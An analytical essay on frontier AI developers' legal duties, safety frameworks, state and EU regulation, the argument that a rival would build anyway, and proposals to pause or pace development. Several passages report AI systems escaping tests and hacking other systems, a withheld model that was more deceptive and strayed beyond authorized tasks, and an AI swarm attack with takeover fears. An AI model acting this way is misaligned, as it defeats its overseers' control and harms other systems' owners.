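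Companies can limit what they are legally bound to do by writing a second document for legal compliance. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for California and the European Union in May 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and contains no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended both that framework and the changes to the main policy, and Mowshowitz summarizes his defense as a need for flexibility. Companies do need room to correct mistakes in a new kind of policy, but a law that makes them follow their frameworks achieves much less than it seems to if it binds them only to the weaker document.

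New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original version would have limited risk directly by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

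The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, test the models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to satisfy the law in some other way.

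Under the code, a developer must decide in advance what level of each systemic risk it would accept, include a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Officials can challenge the limit it chooses. The developer must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it may do so in words. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring a stated probability. The developer must file a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for some other serious harms.

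Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The cases could decide whether EU law covers models that a company is still testing, since some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption exempts them.

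### Frameworks and reasonable care

A developer writes its own framework, but courts decide what reasonable care requires. A jury can find that a threshold was too high or a safeguard too weak even if the company fully followed its framework, just as it can find an industry's customs inadequate. Under section 16 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, even a defendant that complied with a safety statute can be negligent, although its compliance is evidence of reasonable care.

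A safety framework can stop a company from releasing a model, and sometimes from continuing to develop it, before anyone is hurt. The duty of reasonable care applies throughout development, even to dangers for which the framework sets no threshold, but a victim can normally sue only after an injury. A framework that works is therefore better protection against a disaster that would leave no one able to sue.

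Victims can't usually sue a company just for breaking its framework, but if they sue for negligence, they can use a broken promise in the framework as evidence that the company was careless. The company's board can also intervene, its employees can object, and the authorities in California and Europe can seek penalties. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and hires an outside firm about once a year to check that it has followed its procedures, but that firm doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were safe.

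Anthropic's published recommendations for the industry may also be important evidence, because they set out what one of the best-informed companies in the field thinks is needed to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them unless its competitors do, which might persuade a jury that following them alone was too great a burden. But plaintiffs could ask why a company that knew what adequate safety required, and had publicly predicted a substantial chance of disaster without it, went ahead with weaker precautions.

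## Pausing, and the reply that a rival would carry on

A developer can publish its estimates, accept liability, buy insurance and follow its own framework while still building something it thinks might kill everyone. If it believes its own estimates, perhaps it has to stop building.

The argument for stopping is that the example developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, has no proven way to control the systems it fears, and doesn't have the consent of the people it endangers. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A driver who can't see the edge has to stop, not just slow to 50.

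Some of the people closest to the technology want to pause development. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

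Developers usually answer calls to pause by saying that a rival would build the same thing less safely. Stanciuc calls this a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the danger but nobody believes they can stop alone.

### The replacement defense

This defense compares the risk from the whole industry if the developer continues with the risk if it alone stops. The difference is the developer's own contribution to the risk, compared with closing down.

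Suppose that industry risk is 10% if the example developer continues and 9.5% if it stops. Its contribution is half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths, and it should stop unless its work does at least that much good. But if less careful companies would take its place and raise the risk to 10.5%, stopping would add 40 million expected deaths, and the developer should carry on, even though it states the same 10% in both cases.

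Several effects pull in opposite directions, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Effect of stopping alone (percentage points) | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own AI can't cause the catastrophe | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Less careful rivals take over its customers and researchers | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| The world loses its safety research | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The race slows down | −0.6 | −0.1 |
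| Its example makes rivals and governments more careful | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total change | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Industry risk if it stops | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The estimates differ by half a percentage point on two lines, which is enough to turn a duty to stop into a duty to continue. Nobody can estimate either line that precisely. Errors in the 10% matter less, because a mistake about, for example, how hard superhuman AI is to control would tend to move both totals in the same direction.

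A developer that found the two estimates equally plausible would expect stopping to make no net difference to the number of lives lost. No board could tell 55% confidence in the first estimate from 45% on a question like this, but the developer would expect stopping to save 4 million lives at 55% and to lose 4 million at 45%.

When the expected deaths are this close, the decision should rest on other considerations. Stopping would remove a 2.5% chance that the developer's own AI will kill everyone. An even chance of doing some good is a weak justification for exposing people to that risk.

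The comparison also omits the options between full speed and closing. Suppose that industry risk would be 9.8% if the developer trained its models more slowly and with stronger safeguards. Even if closing would raise the risk to 10.5%, continuing at full speed would cause 16 million more expected deaths than this more careful approach. The defense might therefore justify a developer's decision to stay open without justifying its present speed.

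### If somebody else would do it anyway

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone equally able would otherwise take it. Glover didn't dismiss the excuse. He was wary of the idea that people should refuse to take part in evil whatever the consequences, because it can put their own moral purity ahead of the victims. But he insisted on counting side effects, including how one person's choice influences others.

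Glover was much harder on people who excuse themselves because their own share of a harm is tiny. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A bandit who stole a whole bowl would plainly harm somebody, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even though nobody could perceive it. By the same reasoning, a developer that adds a tenth of a percentage point to industry risk can't treat its contribution as zero, because it comes to 8 million expected deaths.

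That argument works only if the developer adds to the risk, and according to the replacement defense, it doesn't. Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George the chemist is closer to the situation the defense describes. George is out of work, has a family to support, and opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job at a laboratory that develops them, and mentions that the other candidate would pursue the research with more zeal. If only consequences matter, George should obviously accept. Williams thought the answer was far from obvious, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

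AI developers have a weaker excuse than George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who is offered a job in weapons research. George can keep a zealot out by taking the job, because there is only one vacancy. The AI industry has no fixed number of places, so a careful company that enters it usually joins the careless ones instead of replacing them.

### Joining a race makes it faster

People who distrusted the existing AI developers have repeatedly responded by creating another one. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." They founded OpenAI that December. Some of its staff later left over concerns about its direction and started Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023.

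*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how extra competitors affect the danger of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely a disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill. Hostility between teams can also increase it, because each team then cares more about beating the others. Better information can increase it too, because a team that learns it is slightly behind may see that cutting corners could put it ahead. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which may exaggerate the pressure on real companies.

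The harm a developer does by speeding up AI could easily outweigh the benefit of its extra care. Suppose each additional year of safety research before superhuman AI arrives would lower industry risk by one percentage point. A company that brought that arrival forward by six months would add half a point of risk, as much as the difference between continuing and stopping in the example.

### When every developer says the same

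Any developer can claim that its rivals are less careful, but the least careful developer would be wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell which developer that is, and the companies are poor judges of how careful they are themselves.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated this kind of bias in 1995. They gave pairs of students the same file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Knowing their roles biased how the students read the evidence. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterward.

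An AI executive has a lot at stake and reads the evidence about rivals already knowing which conclusion would keep the company open. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing its share sale, boasting of a $30 trillion market and beating OpenAI when Amodei called for a slower industry. This is a good reason to have people without shares in the company estimate Anthropic's effect on the risk, though it doesn't prove that Amodei is wrong about that effect.

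Even if every developer were right that stopping alone would increase the risk, they might all be better off stopping together. Suppose there are only two companies, and each one's safety research helps the other.

| Industry risk | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 10% | 10.5% |
| Developer stops | 10.5% | 2% |

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops. That description is wrong if both companies care only about the risk. A company whose rival has stopped would then want to stop too, because doing so would lower the risk from 10.5% to 2%. It would want to continue only if the profit from being the last company in the market mattered more to it than the extra 8.5 percentage points of risk.

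Neither company has to be sure that the other will stop. Stopping raises the risk by half a point if the rival continues and lowers it by 8.5 points if the rival stops too, so it lowers the expected risk if the chance that the rival will stop is more than 1 in 18. With four or five rivals, some of them abroad, the chance that everyone stops is smaller. But a company can resume work if nobody follows, so a trial pause risks less than closing for good.

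### Anthropic's case and Coxon's reply

Anthropic has the most developed version of the defense. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented people and so puts pressure on its competitors to match it. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He believes Anthropic has in this way made the risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

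Some outside evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its staff, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

But Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that a company can have some influence on others without leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both admissions to argue that if Anthropic draws its competitors into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race for better safety, and the best available safety is still inadequate, the trade is bad. He is right that the defense gives Anthropic a reason to take part but only a weak reason to be first.

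Amodei's case against a pause goes beyond competition from other American companies. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and developers can make it safe. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise, but he doesn't say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

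The Manhattan Project shows the danger of leaving open what a developer will do if its rival turns out not to be a threat. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Allies had learned that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed.

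Coxon accepts that people at Anthropic understand the stakes. He objects to their conclusion that, since nobody else will act responsibly, "they must do it themselves, despite the risk." He thinks trying to solve alignment in a hurry requires "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better way. An estimate that could as easily be +0.5 as −0.5 falls well short of that confidence. He also thinks there is a better way, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack have made agreements between American developers more realistic.

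Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). They differ mainly over the remedy. Coxon thinks preventing a global race may require a temporary ban on improving AI models, while Amodei wants to slow down without halting. Coxon has the better argument about who should bear the burden of proof, but he doesn't explain in his thread what Anthropic should do if its rivals refuse to cooperate.

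### What a pause would stop

The word "pause" can refer to very different things.

| What stops | What can continue | Example from 2026 | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Using it internally and training its successor | Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | Anyone |
| Training a model | Research with existing models | Anthropic delays its next model by six weeks | Someone who can monitor the data centers |
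| Using a new model for AI research | Research with older models | Anthropic promises a 14-day wait | Someone inside the company |

OpenAI has also paused training. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to do so, Axios reports. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a two-week halt in August. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was not a response to any particular incident.

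Delaying a training run may achieve little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from a model built by his organization, the AI Futures Project. Delaying one run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Waiting 14 days before using each new AI model for research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if the company kept it up. Waiting 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

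Waiting periods have a larger effect because new AI models help to build their successors, so each delay holds up the next generation and the lost time accumulates. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are still modest because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from a single model of an unprecedented process, so they are better for comparing kinds of pause than for predicting dates.

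Amodei has written that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait about a tenth. When Häggström learned of the 14-day promise, he decided that his image of a car slowing to 50 kilometers an hour was too generous and changed the speed to 85.

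A pause also needs conditions for starting and ending. A developer can stop unilaterally and unconditionally, stop if its models pass a danger threshold, or stop if its rivals do. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing the race. His plan would give the developers a reason to negotiate quickly, but it depends on the American lead lasting through the talks.

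### Promises to stop

OpenAI made the first well-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It worried that the last stage of building AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work would become a race without time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building such AI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

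The clause directly addresses the replacement problem, because it would turn two competing projects into one. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values, and it appears never to have applied the clause. If its leaders now expect such AI within two years, they should explain why none of their competitors qualifies.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward disaster. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the total risk.

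The replacement defense had been in a footnote, and in February 2026 Anthropic moved it into the main text of its policy. The company removed its pledge to halt, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry, The Straits Times reports. According to *Time*, the new version still promised to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition is sensible because a company in the lead can slow down without immediately losing its place, but Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it applies.

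OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in 2026. It had planned to release the model in October but dropped the plan, according to a Reuters report of September 28, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

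So a leading developer can give up a release for safety reasons in the middle of a race and still compete. This weakens the claim that any unilateral restraint is futile. The case is much weaker evidence that a company could stop development altogether, since OpenAI kept developing models and had a replacement ready within weeks.

### The calls for joint pacing

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers asked the U.S. government for help with the problem that if one developer stops, its rivals might carry on. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). More than 1,200 people signed, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,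 and Meta*). They asked for the ability to slow down if it became necessary, but did not say that it already was. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and he feared that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over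 the entire internet within six to 12 months.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

By late November Congress had passed no new law. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements:

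- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block the training or release of models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities.

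On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation", according to VandeHei and Allen.

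David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He argued that large developers could absorb the plan's fixed costs, but that it wouldn't work for the many small custom models spreading through businesses. In September he had already asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

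Sacks is right that no law stops Anthropic from waiting 60 days instead of 14, but his question has less force for steps that work only if everyone takes them. Whether the rules would amount to regulatory capture depends on whom they cover. California exempts smaller companies from its strictest requirements, and Congress could do the same. A waiting period would burden the company with the best model most, which makes it an unlikely way for a leading company to protect itself. But a general slowdown could also preserve the leader's advantage, so Karpf has good reason to say that Amodei shouldn't be the one to set the pace.

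### Verification and competition law

A developer that stops because its rivals have promised to stop needs to know that they have stopped. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

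The most useful kind of pause seems to be the hardest to verify. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model, and its use of chips and electricity offers clues about a large training run, but only someone inside can tell which models its researchers are using. Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to checking any promise, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. China is unlikely to admit American evaluators on those terms. Lifland thinks this obstacle matters more than Amodei allows, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter.

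American competition law is another obstacle to a joint pause. A company may stop by itself, but section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court struck down the ban and refused to consider the argument that competition itself was unsafe.

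This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969 the U.S. government accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to put off expensive safeguards or keep out a new competitor.

Even a public offer to stop if others do could raise antitrust problems. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A developer could reduce this risk by making its offer conditional on a law or a government-approved agreement. Competitors may also lobby together for legislation, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that such lobbying doesn't violate antitrust law. Developers can therefore legally pursue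 a joint slowdown through government, even though they can't simply agree on one among themselves.

### What a developer that can't stop alone owes

A company that says it would stop if its rivals did should be willing to promise that. The promise wouldn't require it to do anything until its rivals were bound too. Refusing would give people reason to suspect that competition isn't its real reason for continuing.

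A developer might have other reasons not to pause, such as the medical benefits of AI. If so, it should defend its conduct on those grounds and stop claiming that its rivals leave it no choice. Amodei at least says openly that he considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible.

A developer could easily make an empty promise to pause by setting conditions that nobody will meet, such as proof that every laboratory in the world has stopped. Smaller steps would be more credible. The example developer could wait 14 days on its own, and promise to wait 60 days once a law holds its four main American rivals to the same rule and evaluators can check that they comply. It could promise to halt training completely if China joined an agreement with inspections. Each promise would state who has to act, what they have to do and who decides whether they have done it.

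The developer should also support binding rules, because without them its condition for pausing may never be met. A company that blames the lack of a law for its conduct can't reasonably fight that law or stand aside while others do. It should give legislators the evidence behind its estimate, accept restrictions that cost it money and tell its lobbyists to argue for them. OpenAI's call for shared limits is hard to reconcile with its earlier support for an Illinois bill that would shield developers from liability for mass deaths. Amodei is more consistent. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he opposes any weakening of tort liability and wants states to remain free in most areas to go further than federal law.

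This duty doesn't extend to every bill. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed suspending AI development until the United States has a federal AI regulator. A developer could reasonably object that the bill wouldn't bind China, but not that it would fall behind its American competitors, because they would have to stop too. The companies also shouldn't write the rules themselves, because they have so much money at stake.

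Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that their leaders have joined the calls for legislation, although the White House may resist. If no law passes, the example developer can still argue that closing down alone would make things worse. It can't use that argument against the slower program that would reduce industry risk from 10% to 9.8%, because the 9.8% figure already accounts for what its rivals would do.
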